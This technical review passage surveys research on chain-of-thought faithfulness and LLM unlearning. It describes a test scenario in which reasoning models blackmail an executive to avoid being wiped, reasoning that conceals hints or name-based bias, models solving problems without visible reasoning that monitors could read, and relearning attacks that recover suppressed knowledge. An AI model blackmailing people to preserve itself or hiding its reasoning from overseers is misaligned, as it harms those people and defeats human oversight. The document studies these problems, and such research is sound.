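The researchers applied this test to 20 solutions to hard math problems, half of them wrong. The solutions came from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations. When the researchers instead interrupted the model and forced an answer, calculations had the most influence.

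Both results can be right. Once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, it will do the arithmetic in one form or another, so replacing one line of arithmetic rarely changes the final answer. But if the model is forced to answer early, it can't use arithmetic it hasn't done yet.

Resampling measures a total effect, because everything after the sentence can change. To get closer to the direct effect of one sentence on another, Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to a sentence and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The two measures agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. Blocking attention also puts the model in an off-distribution state. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that blocking one sentence at a time doesn't show what happens when several are missing, and that resampling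 takes a lot of computation. Its method fits a causal model that can learn from both kinds of removal.

### Ideas that come back

The model may write something different in place of a removed sentence, then return to the old idea a few lines later. Chains of thought also tend to repeat themselves. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering single steps revealed little, because the model could still get the right answer from the other steps. Redundancy inside a network poses a similar problem.

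Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by following an idea through the rest of the text. They used a scenario that other researchers had designed to study whether models would blackmail someone. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's emails and learns from them that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m., and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Their reasoning can include statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which makes self-preservation the natural explanation for the threat.

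Macar and colleagues tested four reasoning models, two of them from the Qwen family. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 continuations from every sentence. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the final responses into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labeled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

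They measure how stubborn an idea is by its resilience:

1. Resample from the sentence that expresses the idea.
2. In the new text, find the sentence closest to it in meaning.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the count, move to the new sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when nothing in the new text is similar enough. The count is the resilience.

They then measure the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

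importance of *S*ᵢ = *D*[ *p*(*A*′ | *T*ⱼ ≉ *S*ᵢ for every *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ *p*(*A*) ]

Here *i* is the position of the original sentence, and *T*ⱼ is the new sentence at position *j*. This formula requires every new sentence to differ from the original one, not just the first as in the earlier formula.

Self-preservation was the easiest kind of idea to remove in all four models, disappearing after about 1 to 4 interventions. Its effect on the final response was a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmailed Kyle half the time, a divergence of 0.002 would mean a change of about 3 percentage points. With two equally common outcomes, chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.01 between two batches of 100 continuations, so effects this small are hard to tell from no effect.

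Plan-making sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, were harder to remove and had larger effects. The simpler test from *Thought Anchors* had given all kinds of sentences roughly the same importance. Macar and colleagues also inserted extra self-preservation sentences into the reasoning, which hardly changed how often the models blackmailed. They suggest that the models wrote these sentences to justify the blackmail, and that the sentences didn't drive it.

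### Does this rule out self-preservation?

The experiment gives good evidence that the *sentences* about survival had little effect, but weaker evidence about self-preservation as a motive. Someone who says "I'm hungry" and walks to the kitchen would probably have gone without saying it, but hunger was still the cause. In the blackmail scenario, the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, so a tendency to resist shutdown could affect the model's choice whether or not the model writes about it. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive, because what happens inside a model may differ from what it writes. A more direct test would be to edit the emails so that the company plans to wipe some other system, and see whether the blackmail stops.

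The labels also overlap, which makes the comparison less clear. In one of the study's examples of a plan-making sentence, the model plans to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe, which also states the aim of avoiding the wipe. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to count a plan with an emphasis on self-preservation as self-preservation, which left a lot to its judgment. Some of the effect credited to plans may therefore come from the goals they contain.

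Earlier statements of the same idea could also hide an effect. The formula removes an idea from position *i* onward but leaves the text before it unchanged. If the model wrote about its survival in sentence 5 and again in sentence 20, the first statement could still influence the rest of the text after the second is removed. It would help to report the effect separately for the first time an idea appears in each chain of thought.

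Another problem is that continuations in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways. Suppose half of the continuations mention that the affair gives Alex leverage, and this remark alone is enough to cause blackmail. These continuations also always include a plan, which has no effect of its own. The other half mention neither and don't lead to blackmail. If the tester keeps only continuations without a plan, the blackmail disappears, and the plan seems to have caused it.

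Resampling repeatedly makes this less likely, because it keeps the text up to the point where the plan returns, including the remark about leverage. But continuations in which the plan keeps returning still drop out. Losing them could have exaggerated the importance of plans, which were hard to remove. This is less of a concern for self-preservation, which was easy to remove, although selection could also cancel out a real effect.

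All of these numbers depend on what counts as the same idea. The cutoff is again the median similarity, which has no special connection to meaning. If the cutoff is too high, "I must survive" could return as "the wipe would be the end of me" and be counted as a new idea. If it is too low, unrelated sentences count as returns and the tester discards good continuations. Sentences with opposite meanings can also look similar because they share most of their words. A tester should try several cutoffs and have people check some of the matches.

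### Handwritten and resampled edits

Researchers had often edited chains of thought by writing the new sentence themselves. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy, meaning the model would be unlikely to write that sentence there. An on-policy edit uses a sentence the model could plausibly have written. To get one, they have the model write many possible next sentences and pick those with the meaning they want, such as doubt or concern about ethics.

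They inserted on-policy and off-policy sentences into reasoning about blackmail and whistleblowing. The off-policy sentences included some written by hand, some from other models, and some that the same model had written in a different context. Their effects on the final response were small and unstable, mostly close to zero. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing.

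The table shows what happened immediately after an insertion. "Ignored" means the model continued as if the sentence weren't there, and "plan changed" means it substantially changed its approach. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

| Task | Handwritten, ignored | Resampled, ignored | Handwritten, plan changed | Resampled, plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
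| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored handwritten sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones. A tester who inserts a handwritten sentence and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't use its reasoning. But the models changed their plans almost equally often after both kinds of edit, so their immediate reactions don't explain the large difference in final responses. In mathematics, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

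The resampled and handwritten sentences may also differ in content. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative," responds to a speculative idea just before it about getting hold of Kyle's passcode. A handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this," could go almost anywhere. The resampled sentence could be more effective because it is more specific, regardless of who wrote it. Testing equally specific handwritten sentences could separate the effect of specificity from the effect of who wrote the sentence.

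### Influence that no sentence states

A chain of thought can state a reason that had no effect on the answer, and it can also omit a reason that did. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each one, they picked a chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

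They then took the first sentence of each chain of thought, placed it under the same question *without* the hint, and had the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the suggested answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint's effect could not be traced to a single sentence.

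Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint seems to affect many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. A test that removes one sentence at a time could miss this influence, because each sentence may have a tiny effect even if together they decide the answer.

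The gradual rise would be more convincing with a matched control. Transplanting more of any chain of thought that ends in B should make B more likely, even if the chain was written without a hint. Macar and colleagues could have transplanted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint, and compared the two curves.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compare the reasoning that a model writes with and without a hint. They measure two effects on the probability *p* of the suggested answer:

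direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original reasoning) − *p*(plain question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(plain question, hinted reasoning) − *p*(plain question, original reasoning)

If these three probabilities were 30%, 45% and 10%, the hint would add 20 percentage points directly, and the reasoning it produced would add 35 after the hint was removed. In three small models, the indirect effect of a professor's hint was reliably above zero on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Which effect was larger depended on the model, the questions and the hint. When the answer was in the question's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, so the model's answer depended less on the written reasoning.

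Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful in every respect. To support this, they sampled more chains of thought for each question. With 16 samples, Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor's hint at least once in close to 90% of cases, but extra samples made little difference for two subtler kinds of hint. The first chain of thought is still incomplete even if a later one mentions the hint, and a user normally sees only one sample.

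A third experiment left the hint in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) looked for steps that produced a lasting change of at least 0.1 in the model's chance of success. Chains of thought usually contained such a step without a hint, but most didn't with one. This is consistent with the idea of many small nudges, but also with a simpler explanation, that the hint stays available throughout and can lead the model to the answer whatever it writes. The transplant experiment distinguishes between these explanations by removing the hint.

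A candidate's name on a résumé can have a similar effect to a hint, in a less artificial setting. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for a computing job, changing only the names to suggest different genders and ethnicities. Chains of thought almost never mention such biases, but the model wrote different sentences about the same résumé depending on the name. These differences statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and a white man. That figure comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence than resampling.

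The résumés also showed that a sentence can predict a decision without influencing it much. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, but resampling showed that it had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

### Reasoning that is not written down

All of these tests change what the model writes, so they can't remove reasoning that it does only in its activations. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. It found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes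 without writing any working, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models the institute had tested earlier.

On a broader set of tasks, the figure is lower but also rising. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this length has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Ward and colleagues note that they measured what models can do unseen, which doesn't show how much hidden reasoning models actually do. The trend may continue as models improve in general. In work at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better also reason better without writing it down.

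This makes it harder to interpret a removal that changes nothing. The idea may have played no part in the answer, or the model may have worked it out again without writing it. Macar and colleagues argue that a model in a complicated situation has to write down its goals and conclusions because it can't do all the necessary reasoning internally. This is reasonable for the models they tested in 2025, but the argument gets weaker as models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Noticing that a threat might stop the wipe is probably easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem. If the blackmail experiment gave the same null result for GPT-6 Astra, that would be weak evidence about whether self-preservation was the motive.

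## Unlearning benchmarks: removed knowledge or suppressed answers

When a tester deletes a sentence from a chain of thought or overwrites an attention head, the removal is certain and its effect is in question, as in most of the tests so far. But nobody knows exactly where in its weights a model keeps a given fact, so researchers who want it to unlearn one have to train it further and then check whether that worked. They can easily see that the model has stopped giving the answer, but it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone.

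The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations toward a random direction when it processes text on the unwanted topic. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know". Many methods also train the model on other text to limit damage to its other abilities. Developers want models to unlearn private data, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge, and some researchers have tried unlearning single reasoning steps.

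### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

An unlearning benchmark supplies a forget set, the data the model should forget, and a retain set, the data it should still know. Ideally, it also supplies a reference model trained in the same way but without the forget set. If the unlearning worked, the unlearned model should behave like the reference model. ROAR also retrains a model, but it blanks out part of every example instead of leaving some examples out.

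*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made such a reference practical to train by using 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each one, and the researchers trained existing models on all 4,000 pairs. An unlearning method then has to remove knowledge of 2, 10 or 20 of these authors without harming what the model knows about the other invented authors, real authors and the world in general. Because no other text mentions the invented authors, the researchers can make the reference by repeating only this short extra training without the authors to be forgotten.

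TOFU's main measure of forgetting is the truth ratio:

truth ratio = average score of five wrong answers ÷ score of a reworded right answer

An answer's score is *P*^(1/*n*), where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the answer and *n* is its length in tokens. Maini and colleagues reword the right answer because training inflates the probability of the exact wording. They then divide the average score of the wrong answers by the score of the right one. If the right answer scores 0.5 and the wrong ones average 0.1, the ratio is 0.2, so the model still favors the right answer even if it no longer produces it. The ratio might be close to 1 for a model that was never trained on text about the author. A ratio of 5 would also be suspicious, since a model can avoid the right answer only if it still has some information about it. A statistical test therefore compares the unlearned model's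 ratios with those of the reference model. None of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried was effective.

*MUSE* (2024) uses real text from the Harry Potter books and BBC News. It measures whether a model can still reproduce passages word for word and whether it can answer questions about them. GPT-4 wrote the questions, with instructions to make them impossible to answer from common knowledge.

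*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) targets dangerous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because the questions test related knowledge that is harmless in itself. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so successful unlearning should lower accuracy to about 25%, the rate for random guessing. It should not lower the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A reference model is much harder to make here, because the knowledge comes from documents scattered across the original training data.

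The benchmarks also differ in what counts as success. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) distinguishes untraining, which removes the influence of particular data, from unlearning, which removes a concept or ability wherever it came from. It places TOFU and the news part of MUSE closer to untraining, and WMDP with unlearning. If a model retrained without one news article still knows about the event from other reports, untraining has succeeded but unlearning has failed.

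### Suppression and removal

A model that stops answering questions about an author may no longer hold the information in its weights (removal), or may still hold it but no longer give it in ordinary answers (suppression). Standard benchmark questions can't distinguish the two, just as an ordinary run of a network can't distinguish a dormant backup head from a useless one.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a third possibility between removal and suppression, in which unlearning weakens the internal representation of the knowledge without eliminating it. It uses "true forgetting" only for a model equivalent to one retrained without the data, and concludes that none of the kinds of method it covers achieves this. Suppression may still be enough to stop a chatbot from reproducing a copyrighted chapter, but it is a poor safeguard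 when a model contains dangerous knowledge and anyone can download and modify its weights.

### Changing the prompt

The easiest way to look for suppressed knowledge is to ask differently, for instance by rewording the question, translating it or adding a few examples. If the model then gives an answer that isn't in the prompt and that nobody could guess, the information must still be in the weights.

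*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports an especially clear case of suppressed answers. The researchers had a Llama 2 model unlearn ten of TOFU's fictional authors until it no longer gave their full names. One question asks for the name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The researchers repeated the question and added the start of the answer, up to the name. The added text only restated the question, yet the model completed it with the right name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Across the test questions, the model gave the forgotten name in about 90% of cases when prompted this way.

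The model wasn't trained any further, so the test can't have taught it the names. A model that had never seen these authors might guess "Al-Kuwaiti" from the birthplace, but it would be unlikely to guess the full name. The 0.9 figure is rough because the test covered only ten authors, but it is strong evidence of suppression.

The likely reason is that nearly all of TOFU's answers about names begin the same way. An unlearning method can make such an answer unlikely by suppressing its standard opening, and Yoon and colleagues confirmed that the opening words lost more probability than the names did. When they unlearned with varied wordings of the questions, supplying the opening recovered 0.3 of the names after 25 steps and none after further steps. This looks more like removal, but the model had also lost much of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Its answers about the retained authors scored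 only 0.41 out of 1 for overlap with the right answers, though this was better than the 0.10 after unlearning with the original wording.

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on personal details from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. It asked for the details directly, then with examples in the prompt, and then after further training. Methods that train the model to give a particular substitute, such as "I don't know", were easier to undo than those that only discourage the original answer. Most methods mainly changed the model's last layers and left the middle ones largely unchanged.

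### Probing internal states

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal states, like those used to detect grammar in BERT. It can find knowledge that no prompt brings out, but researchers need to know what it would score on a model without that knowledge.

In November, *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations for a question about a subject with its activations for the same question with the identifying names removed. Peleg and colleagues expected the difference to point in a consistent direction if the model knows the subject and to scatter if it doesn't. In ten models, their main measures of scatter were all higher for the fictitious authors in TOFU, whom the models had never seen, than for Harry Potter. However, the Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least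 five authors, so some of the scatter may come from the variety of subjects.

Peleg and colleagues also checked whether the measures predict recovery after unlearning. More scatter was associated with less recovery from examples in the prompt (rank correlation of about −0.5), but the direction of the relationship depended on the recovery method. They write that there is no true oracle for what a model knows, because training a model without the subject is usually too expensive.

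In May, Rupa and Andy (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*. They trained a tiny transformer, with about 810,000 weights, until it always completed one secret sentence. They then applied five published unlearning methods, four of which reduced the probability of the secret to about 0.0001 or less. After each of the five, a probe still distinguished the secret from a control with 100% accuracy.

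This result is weak evidence because, with only one secret, a probe can succeed by recognizing the text itself. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that the design guarantees a perfect score. A more informative second experiment used a network that had memorized nine secrets and tested the probe on a secret that wasn't in the probe's training data. As a reference, the researchers trained another network on the same openings with a new random ending each time, so it had no fixed endings to memorize. They then trained the nine-secret network to imitate the reference. This reduced the probability of the secrets from about 0.98 to 0.00003, but the probe still scored 0.92, compared with at most 0.66 on the reference.

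Imitation therefore left a trace that the reference doesn't have. But the probe only distinguishes openings that once had a fixed ending from those that didn't, so its success doesn't show that the network still stores the endings. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction the probe used in Pythia-70M, a small language model, the model still recited its memorized texts almost as well as before, so the probe evidently detects something other than what produces the recitation.

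A low probe score can mislead too. After one of Rupa and Andy's own methods was applied, a probe classified every held-out text wrongly and scored 0%. Swapping the two labels turns that score into 100%, so the method had not erased the information completely.

### Recovery after further training

If unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, a little more training might bring it back. Rupa and Andy edited different parts of the tiny network to suppress the secret, then trained it on the secret again. The secret returned within one to three steps, which they take to mean that it was never removed.

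But that training also teaches the secret, and this part of the experiment has no comparison with a network that had never seen it. A network this small might learn one short sentence in a few steps anyway. The results table lists two steps even for the unedited network, which already knew the secret, so differences of a step or two mean little. Reversing an edit to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token, also took two steps. Elsewhere in the study, only zeroing the secret's embeddings brought the probe down to chance. If these were the same edit, the secret came back just as fast even when the probe could not detect it.

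Rupa and Andy also trained the edited network on ordinary text that never mentioned the secret. Over 50 steps, the secret's probability stayed below 0.003 in the edited network and below 0.016 in a randomly initialized one. By this test, the edited network looked like one that had never been trained on the secret.

If further training brings back a forgotten answer, that is better evidence that the model had retained it when the training material couldn't have taught it. Yoon and colleagues trained their unlearned model on other facts about the ten forgotten authors, and none of the names returned. When they instead trained it on questions about the names of other authors, 70% to 80% of the forgotten names came back after 23 or more steps. The training data contained none of those names, so the model must have retained them.

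In a test on Harry Potter, even training on mock Latin placeholder text restored about as much as training on text about the characters. The test measured similarity to the original model's answers, so some of the increase may be a return of style rather than facts. Yoon and colleagues warn that earlier comparisons gave some training sets more steps than others, and that recovery can peak partway through training, so they gave every set the same number of steps and reported its highest score.

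### Collapsed models

A model can also fail to recover because unlearning has ruined it. In September, Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, then gave 11 of the resulting models a fixed amount of retraining. The table shows how much accuracy on the forgotten topics came back, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

| State after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained |
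|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.002 to 0.006 |
| Changed but still working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.059 to 0.302 |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.000 to 0.012 |

RMU regained 0.27 and Adaptive-RMU 0.30, probably nearly everything they had lost. Gradient ascent had cut accuracy by 55% of its original value, down to chance, so the original accuracy must have been around 56%. RMU's 48% cut would then be about 27 points, and Adaptive-RMU's 54% cut about 30.

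The collapsed models recovered almost nothing, but they could no longer handle ordinary text. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen by a factor of hundreds or thousands on encyclopedia articles. From the recovery scores alone, these methods might have looked the most thorough. The almost unchanged models also recovered nothing, because they had lost no knowledge. A recovery score is therefore meaningful only alongside the accuracy before and after unlearning and a test of general ability.

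Testing neighboring knowledge also helps, as a kind of matched control. RMU lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions by 48% of its original value, but it also lowered accuracy by 28% on ordinary virology, college biology and computer security, which it was supposed to leave alone.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Methods that suppress more have more to regain, so a fair comparison starts them at similar accuracy. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in May, also with Llama-3.1-8B, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They used a design from an earlier study to reduce the chance that retraining would teach the answers. The model unlearns a set of facts, is retrained on 80% of them, and answers questions about the other 20%. The two parts share as little information as possible, so improvement on the 20% should mostly come from knowledge the model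 still had.

The table gives percentages for the cybersecurity questions. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that turns the output of some of the network's blocks away from its original direction. CIR and MCU are additions that steer the unlearning away from the directions in which the model's activations vary most.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | General knowledge (MMLU) |
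|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

After unlearning, models treated with RMU, MLP Breaking and the last method had similar accuracy. Retraining brought accuracy almost back to the original level for the first two, but raised it by only 5.7 points for the last. The model treated with the last method still did well on general knowledge, so a collapse in its overall ability doesn't explain the small gain.

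The starting points weren't quite equal, though. MLP Breaking with CIR began at 20.2%, below chance, and rose by 17.0 points. MCU's rise seems 11.3 points smaller, but about half of that difference comes from MLP Breaking's lower starting point. After retraining, the two methods were only 5.6 points apart.

Slow recovery also doesn't prove removal. Xiao and colleagues' own theory is about how fast retraining reverses a change:

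share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* × σ² × *T*)

Here σ² is the normal variance of the activations in a given direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps, and *c* is a constant. If *c* × σ² × *T* is 3, retraining reverses 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses only 3%, and reversing 95% would take a hundred times as many steps. By this formula, the method slows recovery of the knowledge but doesn't necessarily delete it. Xiao and colleagues also argue that even unlimited retraining can't reliably reverse the changes in low-variance directions, because the training signals there average out.

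### The never-trained reference

To tell recovery from learning, a tester can give the same further training to the unlearned model and to a model that never saw the material:

evidence of retained knowledge = gain of the unlearned model − gain of the never-trained model

RMU gained 25.9 points in the table above. If a model never trained on the removed facts gained 3 points from the same retraining, about 23 of RMU's points would be evidence of retained knowledge, but if it gained 25, the retraining itself would explain nearly all of the recovery. This comparison is necessary even when the tested facts are kept out of the retraining, because the model may get better at the question format or work out some answers from related facts.

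For knowledge that comes from ordinary training data, the cleanest reference is a model trained from scratch on data without that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models, each with 6.9 billion weights, after filtering out documents likely to contain the kind of biology that WMDP tests. They trained another on the unfiltered data for comparison. The filtered models did much worse on questions about this biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

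O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as long as models trained on the full data and then given safeguards, including one that scrambles the processing of harmful text. Evidently, teaching this material to a model that lacks it takes far more training than restoring it in a model that learned it and then had it suppressed. This is the best reason to treat fast recovery as a sign of retained knowledge, at least for a large body of knowledge like this one. The evidence is weaker for a single short secret, which any model might learn quickly.

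Filtering takes less than 1% of the computation used for training. Most of the computation goes into a new training run, here on 550 billion tokens, for each body of knowledge that a tester wants a reference for. To save computation, O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of WMDP's biology questions right, which left it well short of the best models of its size.

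A filtered model isn't a perfect reference either. A filter can miss relevant documents, and this one deliberately removed too much. The stricter version dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Some of these were probably ordinary biology. A model without that background may learn the dangerous material more slowly, so an unlearned model that still has it could seem to have retained facts when it is only learning them faster. Training another model without a similar amount of harmless biology would show how large this effect is.

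The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. A tester who adds related documents or examples to a prompt should therefore give the same prompt to a filtered model, to see how much of the answer comes from the added text.

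## Using unlearning to test explanations and claims of discovery

Unlearning can also serve as the removal step in a test. If a model gives a fact as its reason for an answer, a tester can make the model unlearn that fact and ask again. Researchers have used this to check chains of thought. They have also tried using it to test whether a model can work out a scientific result rather than recall it from training. In both uses, unlearning may only suppress the knowledge, and it may damage more than its target.

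### Unlearning one step at a time

After a tester deletes a fact from a model's chain of thought, the model can still use it, because the fact is still in the weights. Suppose a model writes that metals conduct heat and concludes that a metal spoon will warm up in hot soup. If the tester deletes the sentence about metals, the model can reach the same conclusion without writing that fact.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, separate two questions that such a test mixes up. Contextual faithfulness is about whether the answer depends on the written text. Parametric faithfulness is about whether the written reasoning matches what the model draws from its weights (also called parameters), and they argue that a tester can measure it only by changing the weights. Their method, FUR, works like this:

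1. Have the model answer a multiple-choice question directly, and again after writing a chain of thought. Keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. Split the chain of thought into sentences, and treat each one as a step.
3. Train the model to unlearn one step.
4. Ask the changed model for a direct answer, without any reasoning, and compare it with the original answer.
5. Go back to the original model and repeat with the next step.

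The unlearning method is negative preference optimization, which trains the model to reduce a loss. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which also uses FUR, gives the formula:

loss = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (*p*′/*p*)^β)

Here *p* is the probability that the original model gives to the step, *p*′ is the probability that the model being trained gives to it, and β is a constant. The loss falls as *p*′ falls, but its effect on training weakens as the step becomes less likely, which makes the method gentler than gradient ascent. A second term penalizes changes to the model's predictions for steps from other questions. Tutek and colleagues apply the loss only to content words such as nouns and verbs, because otherwise the models often could no longer write out reasoning at all.

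Two measurements check the unlearning, with *p* and *p*′ now adjusted for the length of the step:

efficacy = (*p* − *p*′) ÷ *p*

specificity = share of 20 other questions from the same dataset that keep their original answer

If the step's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.3, efficacy is 40%. If 19 of the 20 other answers stay the same, specificity is 95%. For each model and dataset, Tutek and colleagues used the strongest training that kept average specificity at about 95% or higher. Scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, barely changed.

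The results come as a hard score for the whole chain of thought and a soft score for each step:

hard score = 1 if unlearning any one step changes the answer, and 0 otherwise

soft score = probability of the original answer before unlearning − its probability afterwards

The hard score favors long chains, since a chain of eight steps scores 1 even if only one of them changes the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* proposes instead using the share of steps that change the answer, which would be 0.125 in that case.

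### How often the answer changed

Tutek and colleagues tested four small open models on two sets of science questions (ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA), one set of sports questions, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts. For comparison, they inserted mistakes into the written steps. The table shows the percentage of chains of thought for which the answer changed, with FUR first and inserted mistakes second.

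| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| LLaMA-3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3 | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

FUR usually changed more answers than tests on the text alone did, which its developers take as a sign that those tests may underestimate faithfulness. Phi-3 on StrategyQA is a clear exception to this pattern.

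Tutek and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to rate how well 100 of the steps supported the model's answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the soft scores, or 0.27 excluding steps whose unlearning made the original answer more likely. The researchers conclude that the steps that matter to a model often don't look important to people. That may be right, but a noisy soft score would also produce a low correlation.

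If the answer never changes, they see three possible causes. The unlearning may have missed the knowledge the model used, the model may have had another valid route to the same answer, or the stated reasoning may have played no part. Only the last would make the explanation unfaithful, so they call the hard score a lower bound on how many chains of thought are faithful. That holds only if every changed answer comes from losing the stated reason, not from some other effect of the training.

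### Faithful reasoning or damage near the question

When Tutek and colleagues varied the strength of the unlearning, efficacy and the share of changed answers had a correlation of 0.935. They read this as evidence that the chains of thought are generally faithful, because the more thoroughly a model unlearns its stated reasons, the more often its answer changes. However, stronger training also changes the answers to other questions. These are their figures for LLaMA-8B on StrategyQA, in percent:

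| Efficacy | Chains with a changed answer | Changed answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| 16.0 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| 39.4 | 33.3 | 5.2 |
| 69.5 | 86.7 | 21.1 |
| 77.0 | 90.0 | 32.6 |
| 80.6 | 96.7 | 40.5 |

A model that answered yes-or-no questions at random would change about half its answers, so the model in the last row is close to ruined. Gradually ruining a model would also produce a strong correlation, whether or not its reasoning was faithful.

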